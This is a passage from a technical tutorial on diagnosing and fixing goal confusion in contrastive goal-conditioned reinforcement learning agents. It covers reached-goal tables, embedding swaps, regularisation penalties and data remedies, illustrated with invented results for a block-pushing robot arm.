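Published examples of this comparison are limited. Zheng and colleagues scored only one misleading image and one successful trajectory in their study of arm matching. Ghosh and colleagues' actionable distance would include the 900 uninformative states in its average.

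A related test correlates embedding distance with the true number of steps between states, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree and 0 if they are unrelated. Ziarko and colleagues trained 96 small networks on each of three puzzles and compared this score with each network's final success rate. The correlation between the two was 0.89 and 0.80 on two sizes of Sokoban and 0.90 on the Rubik's Cube. Some of the networks were only 16 units wide, so part of this correlation may just reflect the difference between networks that learned something and networks that did not.

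Sakib and colleagues found almost no relationship between the accuracy of distance estimates and success. Their goal representation lists distances from landmarks, so they could estimate the distance from a state to a goal as the shortest route through any landmark, without training a probe. Across their corrupted representations, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.27, which was not distinguishable from zero. The findings differ probably because the agents use distance in different ways. Ziarko and colleagues search with the embedding distance itself, so an error in it directly changes the next move. The maze agents feed the representation into a network that can learn to use any code that identifies the goal.

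In either case, the correlation is poor at detecting one bad pair. With 1,000 goals there are 499,500 pairs, and moving B onto A changes only the 999 that include B. True step counts are also hard to obtain outside simulators. A recorded robot trajectory shows how many steps one demonstration took, which may be far more than the shortest route needs.

### A table of reached goals

None of these tests shows where the agent ends up. For that, the tester commands each goal many times from varied starting positions and records the result in a *reached-goal table*. Here are two agents with invented results:

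| Agent and command | Reached A | Reached B | Elsewhere | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent, told A | 93 | 1 | 6 | 100 |
| Steady agent, told B | 85 | 8 | 7 | 100 |
| Erratic agent, told A | 61 | 4 | 35 | 100 |
| Erratic agent, told B | 5 | 40 | 55 | 100 |

The steady agent reliably goes to A under both commands. When told to go to B, the erratic agent gets there 40 times and ends up at scattered points on the table the other 60, with no preference for A. More practice might help the erratic agent, but it could just as well make the steady agent go to A even more reliably.

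The two agents' 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method, which works well for small counts) do not overlap on either measure. When given goal B, the steady agent goes to A between 77% and 91% of the time, and the erratic agent between 2% and 11%. The steady agent reaches B between 4% and 15% of the time, and the erratic agent between 31% and 50%.

Rarer confusions take more trials to detect. If the agent goes to A on 5% of commands for B, the chance of seeing this at least once in $n$ independent trials is $1-0.95^n$, which passes 95% at 59 trials. If the agent never goes to A in 59 trials, we can rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Zheng and colleagues used ten trials for each of their real-robot success rates. Ten trials without an arrival at A would rule out only rates above 26% at the same confidence level.

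A single arrival at A when the command was B could also be an accident. To estimate how often this happens, the tester can command an unrelated goal C and count arrivals at A. If that rate is 1%, the tester can command B about 110 times and treat four or more arrivals at A as confusion. This test has an 80% chance of detecting confusion if the true rate for B is 5%. Measuring a 5% rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 commands.

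These numbers assume independent trials. A deterministic policy that starts from the same position every time produces the same result every time, so the starting positions have to vary. Testing 20 pairs in both directions at 59 trials each takes 2,360 trials, which is easy in simulation but takes a week of long days with a real robot arm.

The published work closest to the table is Dash (2026), *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*. The agents moved on small grids and always took the action with the highest learned value, so for a given goal, each cell led to exactly one next cell. Dash followed these steps from every cell to see whether the agent ended up at the goal, at another cell or in a loop. The analysis covered every goal, for a total of 7,760 combinations of goal and trained agent.

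In 54.1% of them, at least half of the starting cells led to a single wrong destination, and fewer led to the goal. The average success rate in these cases was 7.3%, similar to the steady agent. In another 24.5%, the starting cells led to several destinations, and the average success rate was 24.4%, closer to the erratic agent.

Dash also found a quick screening test that checks only the cells next to the goal. When the agent would step into the goal from at most half of these cells, its success rate across all starting cells was usually below 25%. In the main setting, this rule flagged 93% of such goals, and 92% of the goals it flagged were correctly identified. The equivalent test for the arm starts with the block a short push away from B. If the arm doesn't complete even that push, there is no point in running longer trials.

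These agents received goals as coordinates and had no contrastive encoder, so a merged goal embedding cannot explain their wrong destinations. Some of those destinations were loops, and an agent that keeps walking into a wall also stays in one place without pursuing anything. An agent can therefore consistently end up in the wrong place for several reasons. No one seems to have published a reached-goal table for a contrastively trained goal encoder.

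### Why ordinary metrics miss the fault

The two invented agents have the same average success rate, 50.5%. The 44% average in Dash's main setting did not show that success on neighbouring goals in one trained agent could range from perfect to almost none. Benchmarks also often test only a few goals. For example, Sakib and colleagues evaluated each agent on the five goals their benchmark supplies, with 50 episodes each. If no two test goals form a matched pair, the average can be excellent even if the agent confuses every pair on the designer's list.

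Goal confusion barely affects training loss or contrastive accuracy when confusable negatives are rare. Accuracy can even be higher for the worse encoder. On Sokoban, CRTR levelled off at a lower accuracy than the encoder that recognised only the walls, because CRTR's batches included harder negatives from the same trajectory. Comparing accuracies is fair only if both encoders are tested on the same negatives, which should include the matched pairs.

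An automatic success detector can hide the fault completely if it checks whether the final photograph's embedding is close to the goal's, using the same ψ that merged A and B. Under the command for B, it would count all 93 of the steady agent's arrivals at A or B as successes, and under the command for A, all 94. The reported average would be 93.5% instead of 50.5%. Running more trials would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because the detector can't distinguish A from B either.

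This arrangement is common in training. Skew-Fit rewards the agent for a small distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal, and the policy acts on those same embeddings. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* builds on Skew-Fit but sensibly uses physical quantities for evaluation, such as the distance of a puck from its target or the angle of a door.

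A detector trained on a policy's internal features may also be insensitive to the goal. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) trained probes to predict success from the features of π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions, and then swapped the instruction for a different one. The features changed, but their cosine similarity before and after the swap was 0.9985. The probes gave the original, correct goal the higher success score in only 53.7% of pairs, where chance is 50%. With another random seed, and at a deeper layer, the average score was slightly higher for the wrong goal. Such a probe's score may reflect whether a trajectory is going well, regardless of which task the user asked for.

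The safest detectors use information that ψ never processed, such as the simulator's record of object positions, a tracker on the block or a person who looks at the table. A second image encoder is independent only if it has different weaknesses. Two encoders trained with the same loss on similar data may well merge the same goals, as the CLIP-style models did with orientation and position. The tester can check any detector before trusting it by giving it final photographs of A with B as the goal and counting how many pass.

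### Swapping embeddings to locate the fault

If the table shows that commands for B lead to A, the remaining question is which part of the agent is responsible. One way to find out is to replace the goal embedding inside the trained agent and leave everything else alone. When the policy takes ψ(g) as input, the results have a fairly direct reading:

| Vector given to the policy | Where the agent goes | Likely explanation |
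|---|---|---|
| B's, from a better encoder | B | ψ merges the goals and the policy is sound |
| B's, from a better encoder | A | The policy cannot use the distinction, or the vector did not transfer |
| A's, in place of B's | A, with the same actions as before | ψ merges the goals, or the policy ignores its goal input |
| That of an unrelated goal C | C | The policy does use its goal input |
| That of an unrelated goal C | A | The policy ignores its goal input |

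The swap with C is easy to forget, but without it a policy that ignores every command looks the same as one with two merged goals.

A vector borrowed from a better encoder must first be converted, because separately trained encoders use their coordinates differently. The conversion could be a linear map fitted on goals that both encoders have embedded. Such a map learns to reproduce ψ, including its omissions. The converted vector may well encode the correct side of the block if ψ encodes the side at tables 2 to 4 and loses it only at table 1, but it will omit the side if ψ does so at every table.

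With an inner-product critic, the tester can avoid the conversion by fitting a new vector $v$ for B. The tester freezes φ and trains $v$ to give high scores $\phi(s,a)\cdot v$ to recorded state-action pairs that led to B and low scores to others. Under the binary loss, this is ordinary logistic regression. If the critic then ranks the actions correctly, φ still contains the distinction and ψ lost it. If no vector works, either φ has lost it too or the data contain too few arrivals at B. Both encoders may well lose it, because training does little to make φ represent a difference that ψ ignores.

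Many contrastive agents pass the raw goal to the policy, so the policy has no goal embedding to replace. The tester can instead replace the embedding in the critic, sample candidate actions from the policy under various commanded goals, and execute the action that the critic scores highest. Drawing candidates from all possible actions is riskier, because the critic's scores are unreliable for actions unlike those in the training data.

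Published experiments have tested parts of this procedure. Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of a maze the goal's embedding and showed that behaviour can follow an altered embedding. Sakib and colleagues trained a new agent for each goal representation they tested, so their results concern what an agent can learn from a representation. An existing agent might respond differently to the same replacement. The experiments that swapped instructions on π0.5 measured features and success scores but not where the robot went. No published experiment seems to have swapped the embeddings of two matched goals inside a trained contrastive agent and recorded which goal it reached.

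## Choosing a remedy

A goal encoder can fail its tests in several ways, and a repair for one failure may not fix another. For example, spreading the embeddings over more dimensions will not teach an agent which push leads to which goal if the data doesn't include the pushes that differ.

| What the tests show | What to change first |
|---|---|
| The goal embeddings vary along very few directions in every seed | The loss, by adding a penalty on lost dimensions |
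| The spectrum looks healthy, but ψ merges a pair that the recorded actions distinguish | The negatives, then the critic or its training target |
| ψ merges a pair that the recorded actions do not distinguish | The data |
| ψ and the critic separate the pair, but the agent still fails | The policy or its state input |

The case in the last row may be common in navigation. Sakib and colleagues added 256 sines and cosines of a simulated four-legged robot's own position to its state input. In a large maze, success rose from 32.2% to 83.9% with a learned goal representation and from 15.7% to 71.0% with raw goal coordinates. Changing only the goal representation never raised success nearly as much. The extra inputs need no map of the maze, but they did not help in manipulation tasks, so the block-pushing arm would probably not benefit.

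### Penalties for a collapsed spectrum

If only one seed in five has collapsed, training another seed may be enough. If all of them collapse, the designer can add two penalties from VICReg, a method for training image encoders without negatives. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of a batch of goal embeddings with $d$ coordinates. The variance and covariance penalties are

$$L_{\text{var}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\max\big(0,\;v-\sqrt{C_{jj}}\big),\qquad L_{\text{cov}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

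The variance penalty is positive when a coordinate's standard deviation falls below the threshold $v$, and the covariance penalty is positive when two coordinates vary together. Training needs both penalties. For example, suppose $v=1$ and an embedding has two identical coordinates with variance 1. The variance penalty is zero, but the covariance penalty is 1. Shrinking the embedding tenfold would cut the covariance penalty to 0.0001 but raise the variance penalty to 0.9.

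The threshold has to suit the scale of the embedding. If the agent scales its 64-dimensional embeddings to length 1, the standard deviations of the individual dimensions cannot all exceed 1/√64 = 0.125, so they could not all meet a threshold of 1.

Song and colleagues replace the covariance penalty with a redundancy penalty that does not subtract the mean:

$$L_{\text{RR}}=\frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{b=1}^{N}z_{b,i}\,z_{b,j}\Big)^2$$

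Here $z_{b,i}$ is coordinate $i$ of embedding $b$ in a batch of $N$. This penalty and the variance penalty act directly on the output of the state encoder. With 20 training updates per environment step, they raised the overall score of the baseline agent, TD7, by about 22%. On seven difficult control tasks, its normalised score rose from 1.02 to 1.32. The penalties add two weights to tune.

The reason given for leaving the mean in comes from the theory of self-prediction, so it may not apply to a contrastive goal encoder. The redundancy penalty can also miss redundant coordinates. If $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the coordinates $1+u$ and $1-u$ have an average product of zero, although each determines the other. At most one dimension in total can be lost this way, because removing the mean from a matrix of average products lowers its rank by at most one.

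Neither VICReg penalty depends on what the dimensions encode. Encoder B from the first section, which encodes the table but not the block, has equal variance in all three coordinates and no covariance, so both penalties are zero at $v=1$. With an inner-product critic, training can also satisfy the variance penalty by enlarging a nearly unused coordinate of ψ and shrinking the same coordinate of φ. This rescaling can be detected because the spectrum of the scores would not change.

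A penalty also has to be strong enough relative to the main loss. Giakoumoglou and colleagues gave their Gaussian regulariser a weight of 0.05. When they let gradients flow through the targets of their prediction loss, the encoder collapsed early in training, but with a contrastive loss it still reached an effective rank of 89.9 out of 256. When they replaced the contrastive loss with one that only pulls matching images together, the rank settled at 9.4. They attribute this to the main loss having much larger gradients than the regulariser. Increasing the regulariser's weight raised the rank but lowered accuracy.

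Rank was higher with the contrastive loss alone than with this regulariser added, so adding a regulariser to a contrastive goal encoder may not raise its rank. Neither group tested a contrastive goal encoder or measured aliasing between particular goals.

### Deeper encoders

When the recorded actions distinguish two goals that the encoder has merged, the simplest changes to try are larger batches and negatives from the same trajectory, covered in "How the choice of negatives leaves goals unseparated". If the goals stay merged, the network may be too shallow to represent the difference.

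Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers, where earlier work typically used about four. To make these networks trainable, they normalised the activations and added shortcut connections that carry information past each block of four layers. In most experiments, they deepened the policy and both critic encoders together.

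Networks of up to 64 layers performed 2 to 5 times better than four-layer networks in robotic manipulation, more than 20 times better in long mazes and more than 50 times better with simulated humanoids. Performance is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal. The largest ratios start from very low baselines, since the humanoid with a four-layer network mostly fell over or threw itself at the target.

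The most relevant experiment on merged goals is Wang and colleagues' comparison of critics in a U-shaped maze, where the agent had to walk away from the goal first to get around a wall. A four-layer critic gave high scores to places near the goal in straight-line distance, even across the wall, whereas a 64-layer critic gave high scores along the corridor. A critic that relies on straight-line distance could easily confuse two goals on opposite sides of a wall. However, Wang and colleagues plotted scores for only one goal and did not test whether the critics separated pairs of goals.

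Extra depth seems to help mainly when agents collect their own data. On OGBench, a benchmark with fixed datasets, Wang and colleagues found little evidence that extra depth helped, and four-layer networks often had the highest success rates. Zheng and colleagues also found that a small image network beat a much larger one on a fixed dataset.

The main drawback of adding layers is the extra computation, and very deep networks can be unstable. With 1,024 layers, the policy's loss exploded early in training, so Wang and colleagues limited the policy to 512 layers. Jing and colleagues also predict that deeper networks lose more dimensions, although their theory leaves out the shortcuts and normalisation used here. Wang and colleagues did not report the rank of the goal embeddings, so it is worth checking the spectrum again after adding layers.

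### Dual goal representations on OGBench

Dual goal representations change what the encoder learns. Park and colleagues train the encoder as part of a value function for the best recorded actions, whereas a contrastive encoder learns how often the recorded behaviour reached each goal. A separate policy and a second value function then take the goal vector as input.

They tested the method on 20 OGBench tasks, 13 with numerical states and 7 with camera images. These are some of the success rates in per cent, all with the same learning algorithm:

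| Task | Raw goal | Contrastive embedding | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving two cubes | 35 | 7 | 60 |
| Rearranging everyday objects | 46 | 46 | 72 |
| Dribbling a ball with a four-legged robot | 47 | 8 | 31 |
| Moving a point through a large maze | 52 | 1 | 46 |
| Average of the 13 numerical tasks | 34 | 15 | 41 |
| Medium maze, from images | 66 | 48 | 78 |
| Button puzzle with 16 buttons, from images | 65 | 0 | 0 |

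The advantage of dual representations depends on the learning algorithm. With contrastive reinforcement learning, the averages on the numerical tasks were 33% for raw goals, 28% for contrastive embeddings and 39% for dual representations. With an imitation method, they were 20%, 23% and 23%.

This remedy requires an additional value function, which can be trained alongside the agent. Extracting a policy directly from the first value function, without a separate agent, usually gave worse results. One exception was the large maze with the four-legged robot, where success rose from 28% to 58%.

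Park and colleagues measured success but not aliasing, so the contrastive embeddings may have scored low because they merged goals, or because they kept goals distinct but arranged them in a way that is hard for the policy to use.

### Training on action sequences

A single action may provide little information about where an agent is heading, especially if the recorded behaviour is noisy. *Three Steps at a Time* therefore gives the critic a short sequence of actions, so that φ(s,a) becomes φ(s,a₁,a₂,a₃), and has the policy output three actions at once.

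Suppose that 60% of the recorded actions are leftward when the block ends up on the left, and 40% when it ends up on the right. The two outcomes are equally likely whatever the starting state, and the actions are independent given the outcome. One action then carries 0.020 nats of information about the outcome, and three carry 0.058. Separating the outcomes can lower the InfoNCE loss by at most this amount, so using three actions instead of one nearly triples the training incentive to separate them.

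In the experiments, sequences of three actions improved success by 31.7% on average across 18 manipulation datasets and by 93.1% across 11 environments where the agents collected their own data, both in relative terms. The benefit was largest on noisy or exploratory data. Success on one noisy button puzzle rose from 1% to 42%, while the averages on clean recordings of cube and puzzle tasks barely changed. Some results got worse, including a noisy single-cube task where success fell from 86% to 74%.

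The paper also measured how often the critic picked the true future state out of a batch. Adding one action to the state raised this accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding a sequence of 30 actions raised it by about 9.5 points. This accuracy is closer to a test of aliasing than success rate is, but it is averaged over all goals, so one pair of merged goals could easily go unnoticed.

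To check whether the critic's representation had improved, the researchers trained a single-action critic to imitate the sequence critic's scores. The resulting policy chose one action at a time but outperformed the ordinary contrastive agent by roughly 30% to 100% on three datasets for most of training.

The designer has to choose the sequence length carefully. On the single-cube task with strong noise, success peaked at about 72% with five actions. With 30, the critic was more accurate, but success fell almost to zero because it is difficult to learn a policy over such long sequences. Agents that collected their own data also had to carry out all three actions before choosing again, which means a robot arm would react more slowly if the block slipped. When these agents chose again after every step, they did worse than ordinary contrastive agents.

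### Visited-state augmentation

Goals that an agent reaches only late in an episode seldom appear as positives. The method of Nakamura and colleagues, ViSA, adds more of these late states to training. For each future state $g$, it samples another state $g'$ from later in the same episode, with states near the end more likely. A second goal encoder embeds $g$ and $g'$ together. The objective follows from the chain rule for mutual information:

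$$I(s,a;g)=I(s,a;g,g')-I(s,a;g'\mid g)$$

The first term on the right measures how much information the state and action carry about both future states, and the second removes the part that concerns only $g'$. With exact estimates, the objective would be the same as in ordinary contrastive training. Any improvement must therefore come from better estimates or from the extra states regularising the embedding.

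In six simulated tasks, each with three training runs, ViSA generally matched or outperformed earlier contrastive methods. On a real robot hand turning a valve to a chosen angle, it succeeded about 60% of the time, roughly 1.5 times the rate of the earlier method. Adding unrelated states, or adding late states without the subtraction, gave worse results than ordinary training.

Nakamura and colleagues had to tune the sampling of late states by hand, which they describe as laborious and task-specific. They measured success and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, but did not test whether particular goals had merged. The extra states all come from existing episodes, so the method can make better use of rare outcomes but cannot add outcomes that are missing from those episodes.

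### Passing the raw goal to the policy

Giving the policy the original photograph instead of ψ(g) restores the information lost when ψ merges different goals. As the earlier examples showed, the policy learns to use that information only if part of its training, such as a strong imitation term, does not depend on ψ.

In Park and colleagues' raw-goal runs, both the policy and the value function received the original goal. This did much better than the contrastive embedding with one algorithm but slightly worse with imitation. On the image puzzles, how the network combined the images mattered more than whether it received the raw goal. Success on the two puzzles was 22% and 65% when one network processed the state and goal images together from the first layer, but zero on both when separate networks processed the same raw images first.

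Using a joint network for a contrastive critic takes a lot of computation. With 256 state-action pairs and 256 goals, an inner-product critic embeds each item once and then computes all 65,536 scores with one matrix multiplication, whereas a joint network has to process all 65,536 combinations. An option that takes less computation is to keep ψ for contrastive training and train the policy with a second value function that uses a joint network, provided that this value function learns from rewards or outcomes that don't depend on ψ.

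### Goals that the data never tell apart

None of these remedies can reliably separate two goals if the data lack the actions that distinguish them. In the earlier tumbling-block example, a gentle left push would leave the block upright 90% of the time, but the data contain only hard pushes.

In a second hypothetical world, hard pushes work the same way, but a gentle left push leaves the block on its side 90% of the time and never upright. Since nobody recorded a gentle push, both worlds produce the same data. Any training method, whatever its loss, therefore produces the same agent in both.

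Let $q$ be the probability that this agent pushes gently when told to leave the block upright on the left. In the first world, the best possible success rate is 0.90, and the agent's rate is at least $0.45(1-q)$ below that. In the second, a hard left push is best, with a success rate of 0.45, and the agent's rate is at least $0.45q$ below that. For any $q$, the gap is at least 0.225 in one of the two worlds. A different loss, such as one that reconstructs the image, could give the upright and fallen blocks different vectors, but the agent still could not learn from it which push leaves the block upright and which knocks it over.

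Two attributes that always occur together cause a related problem. If the block was always on the left at table 1 and on the right at table 2, an encoder that recognises only the table can give every recorded photograph the same vector as an encoder that recognises only the block's side. Any loss that depends only on these vectors is then the same for both encoders. An image-reconstruction loss can also be equally low for both, because the block's side can be inferred from the table. Labelling the existing photographs "left" or "right" does not help, because the table also predicts the label.

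New photographs can break this link. The designer can have the block placed on the right at table 1, photographed and labelled by side, and train ψ to predict the label. This takes no robot time, but the encoder learns only what the goals look like. The critic can't learn how to reach them unless the data include pushes in both directions at table 1, or at least pushes elsewhere that the network can generalise from.

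An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the data matter. They trained a deep and a shallow network on experience collected by a third agent. When that agent used a deep network and explored well, the deep network trained on its data did much better than the shallow one. When the agent used a shallow network and explored poorly, both trained networks did badly.

A few new trajectories may have little influence in a large dataset, so the designer can sample them more often. In the tumbling-block example, separating upright from fallen blocks can lower the loss by at most 0.012 nats when gentle pushes make up 2% of training samples, and by at most 0.096 nats when they make up 20%. The designer should choose which trajectories to repeat by the type of push, not by the result. If the designer repeats only the gentle pushes that left the block upright, the critic will learn that gentle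 pushes never topple it.

### The cost of preserving more detail

An encoder that preserves more detail may also preserve differences that should not affect behaviour. In *Three Steps at a Time*, the critic that received 50 actions had the highest accuracy on its training data but did worse than the 30-action critic on held-out data. Similarly, Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that the penalty that produced embeddings of nearly full rank did not give the most accurate encoder.

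The scale of the detail also matters, although the evidence comes from inputs that describe the state rather than the goal. Among the position inputs that Sakib and colleagues tested, waves 8.5 maze cells long worked best and waves half a cell long worked worst. Very short waves give quite different codes to nearby positions, even though those positions usually require the same action.

Forcing an encoder to discard information is also risky. Park and colleagues tested a method that adds noise to the goal embedding and penalises the information that remains. With one algorithm, it averaged 35% success, compared with 34% for raw goals, but with contrastive reinforcement learning it averaged only 3%, while raw goals averaged 33%.

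A more selective approach is to train the encoder to ignore specific differences. If morning and dusk photographs show the block in the same position, the designer can use either as the positive for a push that led there, and should stop using the dusk photograph as a negative for that push. After any remedy, the designer should retest with goals that may share an embedding as well as goals that must not.

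### A worked decision for the robot arm

Suppose the arm usually pushes the block left at table 1, even when the user asks for it on the right. The designer runs the tests and gets these invented results:

| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached goals | Told right, the arm pushes left in 85 of 100 trials | The arm reliably pursues the wrong goal |
| Effective rank | 19 to 22 in five seeds | No sign of collapse, so no need for a penalty |
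| Left–right distance divided by ordinary variation | 1.2 at table 1, about 6 at the other tables | ψ loses the side at table 1 |
| Double difference of the critic's scores | Close to zero at table 1 | An offset cannot explain the error |
| Recorded pushes at table 1 | 400 to the left, none to the right | The data do not distinguish the goals |

Given the last result, the designer records 100 new pushes at table 1, half in each direction, and samples them often enough that they make up a substantial share of the training batches. If the original data had included 150 pushes to the right, it would have made sense to keep them and try negatives from the same trajectory first, then a critic with three actions. A much deeper encoder would be less promising because the dataset is fixed.

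After retraining, the designer repeats the tests in "Testing whether particular goals are confused" with new photographs and starting positions. Suppose the distance ratio at table 1 rises to 5, and the arm reaches the right-hand goal in 90 of 100 trials and the left-hand goal in 2. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of going left by mistake extends to about 7%, so a user who can tolerate only 1% needs more trials.

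ψ may also learn to use the light instead of the block's position if the operator records all the new left pushes in the morning and all the right pushes at dusk. Alternating the directions throughout the day prevents this. The retest should include morning photographs of the block on the right and dusk photographs of it on the left.
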